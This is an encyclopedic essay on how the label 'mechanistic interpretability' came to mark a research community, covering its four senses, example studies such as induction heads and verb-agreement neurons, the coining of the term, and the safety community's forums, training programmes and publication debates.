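# "Mechanistic interpretability" as a marker of community identity

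## Four things people mean by "mechanistic interpretability"

Mechanistic interpretability is research that examines a neural network's internal parts to try to explain how the network produces its outputs. It is part of interpretability, the wider effort to understand what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 for one particular approach. Within a few years, people were also using it for a looser set of methods, a community of researchers, and sometimes interpretability as a whole. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) separates these uses into two technical definitions and two cultural ones.

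Three groups of researchers do most of this work. The safety community came to interpretability out of concern about the risks of advanced AI, through forums such as LessWrong, training programmes such as MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program) and companies such as Anthropic. Academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, meet at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and, since 2018, at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Mechanistic interpretability is one of sixteen topics in BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026). The third group works in explainable AI (XAI), a wider academic field. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's basic aim as explaining why a model makes the predictions it does. Many XAI methods score how much each piece of the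 input mattered.

### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. In a network that recognises images, one weight may determine how strongly evidence of a wheel counts towards labelling the image "car". *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article on image networks, compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which contain everything the program does but are hard for people to read.

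An activation is a number that the network computes for one input. A unit that detects wheels has a high activation on a photograph of a bus and a low one on a photograph of a lake. Researchers usually call such a unit a neuron. A circuit is a group of connected units that together do a recognisable job. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an image network with a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

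Transformer language models also have attention heads. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attention head moves information from some tokens to others. One simple kind of head copies information about each token to the next position. In "the cat sat", the position for "sat" then also carries the information that "cat" came just before it.

A saliency map explains a single decision by highlighting the parts of the input that most affected it, such as the pixels that most influenced a network to label a photograph "dog". It doesn't describe how the network calculated the label from the pixels. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information,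 but the model may not use it. The probe may even have learned the task itself, relying little on what the model had computed.

To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change something inside it and watch the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the usual measure, the indirect effect of a component z on an output score m for an input x:

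IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the component's value when the model runs without intervention, and z₂ is the value the researcher substitutes for it. A large difference in output means that the output depends on the component. When z₂ comes from running the model on a different input, the procedure is called activation patching.

### The four senses

In the narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" work finds causal mechanisms inside a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe take this idea from the theory of causality, where a causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a system (the causes) into others (the effects). The work must offer causal evidence, which rules out a probe with no intervention. It must also concern what happens between input and output, which rules out experiments that only feed a model sentences and record its answers.

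The broad technical sense covers any work that examines a model's weights or activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow sense to this one may have been inevitable. Mechanistic interpretability is usually defined as reverse engineering a network's algorithms, the wording ICML (2024) used for its first workshop on the subject. Reverse engineering a network requires inspecting it, and because the definition does not specify which methods are acceptable, inspection alone came to count as mechanistic interpretability. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them".

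In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" work is whatever the safety-linked community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the term, used this way, describes a paper's authors "rather than their methods or objectives". Some published definitions mix this sense with a technical one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), distinguishes mechanistic interpretability by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and by its strong motivation towards AI safety. The ambition is at least partly a matter of method, but the motivation belongs to the researcher, since two people could run the same experiment with and without it.

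The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, whoever does it. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect this sense with NLP researchers' adoption of the label as the newer community grew. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno described the field for a 2026 workshop as "the study of how neural networks function", which also seems broad enough to include all interpretability research.

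Three of the four senses are nested. Anything mechanistic in the narrow technical sense is also mechanistic in the broad technical sense, and anything mechanistic in the broad technical sense is interpretability research, so it is also mechanistic in the broad cultural sense. The narrow cultural sense only partly overlaps with each technical sense, and this causes most of the confusion.

A few researchers want a standard stricter than any of the four. Mueller and colleagues point out that in the literature on causality a mechanism is a whole causal chain from cause to effect, and that researchers who call their work mechanistic do not hold themselves to this. They want researchers to aim for an algorithm that is essentially a complete causal graph explaining how the model will generalise. Geiger and colleagues note that the complete causal story is in one sense already known, since anyone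 with the weights can write out every multiplication. That account is useless to a human reader, so they ask for a simpler algorithm that people can follow and that stays faithful to the network. To test it, researchers match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, set those parts to the values they would take on a different input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues warn that without such a check, researchers may tell "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the model's workings.

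Saphra and Wiegreffe read these proposals as a demand for a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a similar demand in its definition of the field: explanations must be causal-mechanistic, meaning they cover the process from end to end, and falsifiable. Few have adopted the rule. It would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this in their talk slides as one reason for the lack of agreement. The people who pressed for the rule did not coin the label. Geiger had published at BlackboxNLP in 2020, and Mueller had been joint first author of an NLP study of grammar in 2021.

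### Four pieces of research under each sense

The best-known result of the early safety-linked work concerns induction heads. The Anthropic report *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how language models continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model tends to predict "sat". Two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour together. The earlier head copies into each position the identity of the token before it, which marks the first "sat" as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head (the induction head proper) finds the position with that mark and raises the probability of the token there. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model is not just repeating memorised phrases.

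Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads as their own example of mechanistic work in the narrow technical sense. Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence for small models than for large ones. In small models, knocking out the heads sharply reduced the ability to learn from context. For large models they had mainly correlations, such as the heads and the ability appearing at the same moment in training, and they said so. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context* (2025) supplied some of the missing interventions in newer models. Zeroing the output of every induction head brought models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance on an artificial prediction task. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before, while removing an equal number of other heads at random did little harm. Induction heads are also mechanistic in the broad technical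 sense and in both cultural senses. They fall short only of the end-to-end demand, which Saphra and Wiegreffe explain would also require showing how the model recognises that the text contains a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that detects when a language model invents names, dates and citations. The researchers had another model, with access to web search, label which of these were genuine in a large set of answers. They then trained a linear probe on the activations h at each token. The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the token belongs to an invention. On Llama-3.3-70B it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against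 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty. The detector is useful, but its success does not show that the model itself uses the direction w when it makes things up, so the probe is not mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. It qualifies under the broad technical sense because it reads activations, and under the narrow cultural sense because its lead authors, Oscar Obeso and Andy Arditi, did the work as participants in MATS.

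The NLP study that Mueller co-led reverses this pattern. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, worked at Harvard, Johns Hopkins, Google Research and the Technion. They asked how models choose between "is" and "are" after a beginning like "The key to the cabinets". For 300 prompts in each of six sentence structures they swapped the subject's number, recorded the value each neuron then took, put that value back into the run on the original sentence one neuron at a time, and measured the change in the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and the right verb form. In GPT-2 they found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of them active only when subject and verb stand side by side. A similar analysis of attention heads gave no consistent picture. The study satisfies the narrow technical sense as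 squarely as anything from the safety community, and in the narrow cultural sense it is not mechanistic at all. (It would fail the end-to-end demand too, since a ranking of influential neurons is not a full path.)

A purely behavioural test can use the same sentence without intervening on neurons. Tal Linzen, also a co-author of the 2021 study, introduced such a test with Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg in 2016. It gives the model the beginning of the sentence and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". As Finlayson and colleagues observe, this shows what the model does, but not how it does it or which components are responsible. The test therefore counts as mechanistic interpretability only in the broad cultural sense.

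| Work | Narrow technical | End-to-end demand | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe for invented facts (Obeso and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons behind verb agreement (Finlayson and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Behavioural test of verb agreement (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

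If someone calls the probe mechanistic but not the neuron study, their criterion cannot be causal evidence. It cannot be inspection of internals either, because both studies inspect the model's internals.

### Sorting papers by their authors

The narrow cultural sense requires a way to decide who belongs to which community, and Saphra and Wiegreffe give theirs in a footnote. Whatever its method, a paper counts as mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability research at ACL. Others had formed the same impression, including the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas, who wrote on Twitter in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

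The criterion lets us compare work that uses the same method and check whether the label still varies with the people, which is how it distinguishes the probe from the neuron study. It cannot prove that the communities are as separate as the two names suggest, because anyone who sorts papers by their authors' networks will end up with two networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe relied on their own knowledge of the field and did not list who belongs to which community. They note that most of the papers they count as mechanistic either use the label or appeared at venues devoted to it, which is some independent support, but also that some of the authors would not use the word for their own work. The criterion also does not determine quality or originality, since whether a technique was new when the safety community took it up depends on what the earlier papers contain.

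This classification also fits some people and papers badly. It has only two categories, so it leaves out explainable AI and most of computer vision. It looks only at lead authors, although collaborations include people from both categories. Javier Ferrando, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as an NLP researcher inspired by work on circuits, is a co-author of the MATS probe paper. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, are both co-authors of the paper by Mueller and colleagues.

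Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and their own criterion would put them there: they published the paper at BlackboxNLP, and both had earlier interpretability papers at ACL-affiliated conferences. Their background matters when reading their history, which describes current work as "often reinventing" the methods of their own community. It matters less for the four definitions, which a reader can check against any paper. They also had contact with the safety-linked community. They thank Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading figure in that community, for discussion and feedback, and Saphra sat on the panel at the ICML workshop in 2024.

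Their slides for a talk on the paper include a simpler measure, a show of hands first for the "NLP interpretability" community and then for the "mechanistic interpretability" one. The footnote has no category for people who would raise a hand both times, or for people who identify with a community other than the one they trained in.

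## 2016 to 2021: two research traditions and the coining of the term

NLP researchers began publishing focused studies of what language models learn about grammar around 2016. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interest in the insides of neural networks back much further, to the 1980s and beyond. Its history of mechanistic interpretability includes Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a small network's internal state changes as it reads a sentence. The studies from 2016 onwards matter more here because NLP researchers later accused the safety community of overlooking them. They dealt at first with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Interest grew quickly once transformers such as Google's BERT dominated the standard language tests.

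### Language: probes, attention and neurons

Probing was the most common method. Researchers trained probes on each layer of a model to predict parts of speech, syntactic roles or sentence length. Many found that the lower layers held information about words and their immediate neighbours. Ian Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of steps in older, hand-built language software.

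A probe's high accuracy turned out to be hard to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite studies in which probes appeared to extract more from random embeddings (untrained vectors) than from trained ones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a remedy. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" is always 7 and "ran" is always 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

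Some NLP researchers were already intervening on models to test whether the models use the information that a probe finds. In a 2018 paper, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes to alter a model's internal states and checked whether the model then handled subject–verb agreement better.

A second line of work concerned whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. An attention head assigns each token a weight, and the weights add up to one. In 2019 separate groups found correlational and causal evidence that certain heads follow syntax, which gave some support to reading the weights as the model's reasons. The same year, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in "Attention is not Explanation" that very different attention weights could often leave a model's prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe, who later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, and Yuval Pinter replied in "Attention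 is not not Explanation" that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. After this dispute, researchers distinguished faithful explanations, which reflect what the model computed, from plausible ones, which people merely find convincing.

Others looked for single neurons that track sentiment, syntax or bias. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of them checked their findings by intervening on the neurons, though few of the methods were causal by design. Critics objected that nobody can reduce a large model to the sum of its parts, and that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers who later studied circuits and sparse autoencoders faced the same objections.

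By 2020 this work had its own venues. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Brussels in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In July 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many researchers in this area had previously struggled to find an audience.

### Vision: saliency maps and a test that some of them failed

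General machine learning conferences paid much more attention to images than to language. Saphra (2021), in *Against Monodomainism*, searched the papers of ICML 2020 with Google Scholar and found 541 that cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and 169 that cited ACL or its sister conferences. The popular image dataset MNIST turned up in 264 papers, and two standard text datasets in 16 between them. These text searches are rough and cover machine learning in general, not interpretability, but the wide gap fits Saphra's complaint that people who worked on image classifiers could say they worked in "machine learning" while people who worked on text had to add that they did NLP.

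In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. The simplest kind shows how fast the network's score f for a class such as "dog" changes as each pixel xᵢ changes. This rate is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, and pixels with large gradients appear bright. Researchers devised many refinements to make the maps cleaner, and usually judged the results by eye.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether the maps depend on the network at all. A network's weights encode what it has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change when the weights change. They illustrated this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights.

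In the first test, they replaced trained weights with random ones and recomputed the map for the same image. They randomised the whole network, randomised it layer by layer from the output end, and randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They measured the similarity of each pair of maps in several ways, including the rank correlation between pixels.

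Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two well-known methods, failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes their maps as independent of both the model's parameters and its training data. Such a map can still look right. An edge detector, a simple image filter, also traces the outline of a dog, but the outline contains no information about how any network recognises dogs.

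Other methods passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomised weights. For one of them, integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. Adebayo and colleagues had therefore discredited particular methods rather than saliency in general. Even a method that passes may explain a decision poorly, since a map can change with the weights and still be a poor account of the decision. Researchers still run the test on new classifiers, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Saphra and Wiegreffe list six other papers from 2016 to 2020 that criticised saliency and similar methods, and a sceptic could conclude that the pictures were unreliable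 without following the details.

### Olah's word for something else

In posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah, who was at Google Brain for part of this period, explains that the term was meant to distinguish the work on circuits from other work of about 2018, "notably saliency maps", because many colleagues there were deeply sceptical of such methods. A senior colleague prompted this by remarking in passing, during a walk, that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this colleague to give circuits a second look. Olah tells a shorter version in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

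The 2024 posts are recollections, but some evidence from the time supports them. *Zoom In*, the article that opened the Circuits series in March 2020, ends with a remark about interpretability researchers' anxiety that others do not take them seriously. It also quotes Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the sanity checks paper, doubting that the field even had the right definitions. Olah therefore had an audience to win over as well as a technical distinction to make, and the term was partly about reputation before there was a separate community for it to describe.

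The Circuits series appeared in the online journal Distill. The plan was to go through InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron, and to publish short articles along the way with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues put forward three claims that they called speculative:

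- Networks contain features, meaning directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons) that stand for something understandable.
- Weights connect these features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best-studied case was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. The images they generated to maximally activate each neuron showed curves. Photographs that strongly activated a neuron also contained curves at the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated those photographs, that neuron stopped firing and the next one in the family started. They then found that each detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors with the opposite orientation. Finally, they set all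 the weights of such a circuit by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

Unlike a saliency map, which explains one decision, a circuit describes how a few neurons behave across all images. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. This approach also cannot fail in the way Guided Backpropagation did, because the researcher reads the algorithm from the weights, and randomizing them destroys it. Olah and colleagues admitted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a model's overall behaviour, and that some neurons were hard to analyse this way. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

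Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach "crucial and novel within computer vision", though Olah and colleagues noted that others had already suggested something like their first and third claims. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had shown in 2014 that early layers of an image network detect edges and later layers respond to more complex patterns. Most of the novelty was in the second claim, that one could trace the weights from feature to feature and recover an algorithm.

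Olah gave the research programme its name, but safety and NLP researchers were already talking about mechanisms. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" does not occur in *Zoom In*. The adjective appears only in a closing note on contributions, which dates Olah's first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe place the first public use of the full term in the Circuits series as a whole, which ran until April 2021. Safety researchers were already using the adjective. Daniel Filan, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), wrote about mechanistic transparency on the AI Alignment Forum in June 2018, in a post that CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). His later essay *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* calls mechanistic transparency the most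 exciting kind. In NLP, Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis used "mechanisms" for the algorithms inside a model.

### From image models to language models

Several of the Circuits researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they began a successor series about transformers. Its first article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), contains the earliest explicit definition of the term. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Elhage and colleagues give safety as a reason for this work, hoping to explain current problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

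The Circuits researchers had already compared a network's weights to a binary, which is a program in compiled form. In the talk, Olah extends the comparison by matching a network's architecture to the processor, its activations to the program's state at a given moment, and its features to variables. The comparison fails in one respect, because training produces the weights directly and there was never any source code to recover. Olah expects any interesting network to be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

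Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest transformers they could. One with no attention layers converts each token into a vector with a matrix W_E, and converts that vector into scores for the next token with a matrix W_U. The whole model is the product W_U W_E, and the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads, the model becomes a sum:

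T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

The first term is the same direct path as before, with Id meaning that nothing moves between positions in the text. Each head h adds one more term. Aʰ is the attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the product in brackets gives a token's effect on the next-token scores once the head attends to it. Because the terms add up, a researcher can study each one separately and, without training a probe, write it out as a table of rules such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely." In two-layer models, the same method led to the discovery of induction heads. The work covered only small models without MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness.

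"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also acknowledged earlier work. Its related-work section credits previous studies of attention heads, and the paper describes most of its mathematical observations as not new. It gives a partial answer to the dispute over whether attention patterns explain a model's behavior. A head's pattern is a fair guide when the head acts alone, but it can mislead when heads in different layers combine. For example, an induction head's pattern shows which token it is about to copy, but not its dependence on the head in the layer before. A gradient-based map might also miss that dependence. The paper describes probing as probably the largest strand of research on BERT, says it cannot do that literature justice, and refers readers to a review by Anna Rogers and colleagues. So the charge that the safety community ignored earlier work doesn't fit its first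 major paper on language models very well, although a newcomer who skipped the review would have missed most of what NLP researchers had done.

Elhage and colleagues said their work differed most from earlier studies of attention heads in its goals. They wanted to explain the mechanism end to end, whereas earlier studies had described attention patterns empirically. They also contrasted their "mechanistic" focus with "top-down probing approaches". In 2020 the term had implied a contrast with saliency maps, but now the contrast was with probing, a central method in NLP interpretability.

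The move to language mattered because NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods. A term that distinguished its users from saliency researchers therefore did little to distinguish them from the people already studying language models. Those people examined attention heads and neurons, and some of them intervened on what they found. Finlayson and colleagues had published their neuron-by-neuron experiments on GPT-2 earlier in the same year. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that in language the newcomers' goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field".

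That is a little too strong. Multiplying out the weights of a small transformer is not probing, and Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the research on induction heads went beyond earlier catalogues of single heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together. Barez and colleagues say more cautiously that researchers in vision and in NLP asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, and often treated their work as separate lines of research. Saphra also co-wrote that survey, so the two accounts are not independent. Even on the cautious account, the name carried over a contrast that no longer held, because calling one's work on language models "mechanistic" in 2021 implied that the existing work was not mechanistic, when a good deal of it was. The forums, training programmes and guides that grew up around the term over the next two years brought in many people who had never read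 the earlier work.

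## 2021 to 2023: how the safety community built its own field

Until mid-2023, people who came to mechanistic interpretability through AI safety mostly published on the web. Anthropic put its articles about transformers on its own site. Others posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where people worried about advanced AI share and discuss research. They also talked on Discord and Slack, and some met at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the findings rarely reached academic venues, or even arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post papers before peer review.

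### Who was in the conversation

In November 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, summarised discussions among these researchers. It listed Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research (an AI safety lab) and itself as the five organisations working on mechanistic interpretability. It also mentioned "numerous academic and independent researchers", but named no university group. Olah and Nanda were among the contributors it thanked. Conjecture noted that most of the work happened outside academia, unlike in other sciences, and that most of the researchers valued the field mainly as a means to AI safety.

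Conjecture also argued that if advanced AI was coming soon, it made little sense to grow the field by waiting for researchers to advance through academia. It suggested computational neuroscientists as a ready source of recruits, along with physicists, computer scientists and engineers. It did not single out NLP researchers, although BlackboxNLP had been running for four years by then.

The summary reflects the people Conjecture talked to, and Conjecture warned that it might not represent all of their views. Its examples of good causal work included a 2022 academic paper, usually called the ROME paper, which located where a language model stores facts. Kevin Meng wrote it with colleagues including Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP co-founder. So some academic papers did reach the safety community, even if few of the academics took part in its discussions.

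### How newcomers arrived

The training programme MATS started in 2021 and, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, became a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. Redwood Research ran a sprint called REMIX, in which participants looked for new circuits in language models. Student societies at some elite universities discussed existential risk and interpretability over meals. Grants from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund helped sustain these efforts, as did PhD fellowships from the Future of Life Institute.

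People who wanted to start on their own could use Nanda's teaching materials to learn enough to attempt original research, without enrolling at a university or reading an ACL paper. Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic, then did independent research and wrote for newcomers before joining DeepMind. In February 2023 he described the materials on AXRP, a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, who had written about mechanistic transparency in 2018. They included a software library for examining language models, video walkthroughs of papers, a list of 200 open problems, a glossary, and a guide meant to prepare complete beginners to attempt original research.

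Nanda told listeners that the field had "a really unique vibe", unlike anything else he had met in machine learning. He described the work as part mathematics and part natural science, with experiments that were quick to run because they were just code. He said it was worth trying because some people who would be a bad fit for other areas of AI safety might enjoy it. Much of his description of how the work feels would also fit the neuron experiments of Finlayson and colleagues.

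Very few people wrote the introductions to the field. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the most accessible ones as "scattered in a blog or list format" and cites seven examples. Nanda wrote three of them, Olah wrote or led another three, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues wrote the seventh. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular guides often begin their language model readings with work from 2021 or 2022, which leaves out nearly all earlier NLP research on probes, attention and neurons. Two of their three example guides date from 2024 and the other from 2023, so they are better evidence about the end of this period than its beginning.

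### Nanda's explainer

Nanda hoped that *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) would be a canonical source for the field's concepts, and he suggested that newcomers read it through for an overview. He kept the usual definition of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering.

In a section called "The Broader Interpretability Field", Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability with other kinds of research. Black-box interpretability, in which he included saliency maps, is mainly about a model's behaviour. White-box interpretability examines activations and weights, and he thought it arguably included mechanistic interpretability. He wrote that researchers in explainable AI may care more about whether an explanation is useful to a user than whether it is true to the model's computation. He also included an entry on BERTology, the study of BERT, with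 a link to a review.

Nanda did not draw a firm boundary from these comparisons. He wrote that the field was young and still working out its definition, and that it "mostly feels distinct to me". He said it differed in its culture, its research taste (which results and directions people find exciting) and the kinds of evidence people care about most. He called the section an attempt to put these "vibes" into words.

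The standards of evidence are the easiest of the three to check. Nanda explained his when he discussed a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, who investigated how a small version of GPT-2 predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". They found 26 attention heads involved in the task. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use that information to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues established this mainly by intervening on the heads and the connections between them. Nanda considered such interventions great evidence when done well, but slightly less rigorous than reading the algorithm directly from the weights, which he called the gold standard. For example, the interventions showed that some signal was steering the later heads but did not identify it.

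Nanda did not apply this standard to every technique he listed. If he had, the label would have had a technical meaning. He counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, along with collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which he admitted gives only weak evidence. He listed saliency maps and probes under "Non-MI Techniques". Neither technical sense of the label fits this classification, since the narrow one would exclude the collected inputs and the broad one would include probes.

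Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that Nanda credited activation patching to the ROME paper and counted the technique as mechanistic, yet listed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. (They note that the credit was wrong too, since other researchers had applied the technique to neural networks two years earlier.) Listing ROME as non-mechanistic is defensible, because ROME is also the name of the paper's method for editing a model, for instance to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and someone can edit a model without trying to explain it. The same defence does not work for probes, because researchers use them to understand models.

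Nanda qualified his lists, saying that he was biased, that he knew mechanistic interpretability much better than the wider field, and that his notes on other techniques probably contained errors. The lists also went out of date. In 2023 he wrote about attribution patching, which uses gradients, the basis of many saliency maps, and he later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A researcher could thus adopt methods from the non-mechanistic list and still belong to the field, so the label depended more on who did the work than on which techniques they used.

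### Reasons for staying outside journals and conferences

Speed was one reason for publishing outside peer review. The LessWrong post *Publish or perish* urged safety researchers to make their work legible to academics, but some commenters thought academics should change their habits instead. One, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" when reviewers could comment in public. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a later piece of journalism in Transformer, also reports that AI research moves too quickly for traditional peer-reviewed publications to keep up.

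This explains why researchers would post first, but not why they would avoid conferences altogether, since they can post a result and submit it afterwards. The study of John and Mary appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, as did Nanda's own study of grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training examples. A reader who replied to the Transformer article wrote that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference.

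Submitting a paper took effort. Nanda complained on AXRP that preparing the grokking paper had meant crafting a narrative to fit "academic shibboleths". Researchers who mainly wanted to reach others working on AI safety had little reason to make that effort, because those readers were already on the forums.

The third reason was a worry that publication would make AI more dangerous. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collected the arguments and several people's opinions. Understanding how a network works may help people build a better one, either because the research itself reveals an improvement or because it gives others ideas. Chan later recalled, in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, that a paper on H3, a new model architecture, had helped prompt the 2023 post. Safety researchers on Twitter had worried that interpretability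 research had led to the design.

Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capability papers that had drawn on interpretability research, and concluded that it had contributed very little to AI progress so far. This did not especially reassure them, because they thought the risk probably grows as the research becomes more useful. The record might only show that interpretability was not yet good enough to help anyone. They recommended deciding case by case. Researchers should publish work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and show riskier work to a small group of trusted people first.

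Some people wanted to restrict who could see interpretability research. Nate Soares, when asked, said he would ideally create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. James Payor commented that Anthropic's transformer articles were great work but had probably been harmful to publish, and said he preferred invitation-only workshops. Nanda was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis", although he had told AXRP that if his work did net harm, his best guess was that it would be by helping to advance AI capabilities.

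Much of this disagreement depends on how interpretability makes progress. If the field needs one great insight, a small group might find it in private without losing much. A commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who thought progress would more likely come from tools that thousands of people use, complain about and improve. In that case, secrecy would greatly slow the work, and the safety community would lose most of the benefit it hoped to protect.

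### The case for engaging academics

Hobbhahn and Chan also saw benefits in publishing, since other people can build on published work and find its mistakes, and researchers take more care when they expect an audience. They thought mechanistic interpretability was especially well suited to academic venues because it was less speculative than other safety research and overlapped with established fields. Nanda wanted "significant effort from academia" and accepted that this would bring in people who were excited about making AI more capable. He wrote on Twitter that he was adapting the grokking study to academic interests and language, hoping to get academics interested in the field.

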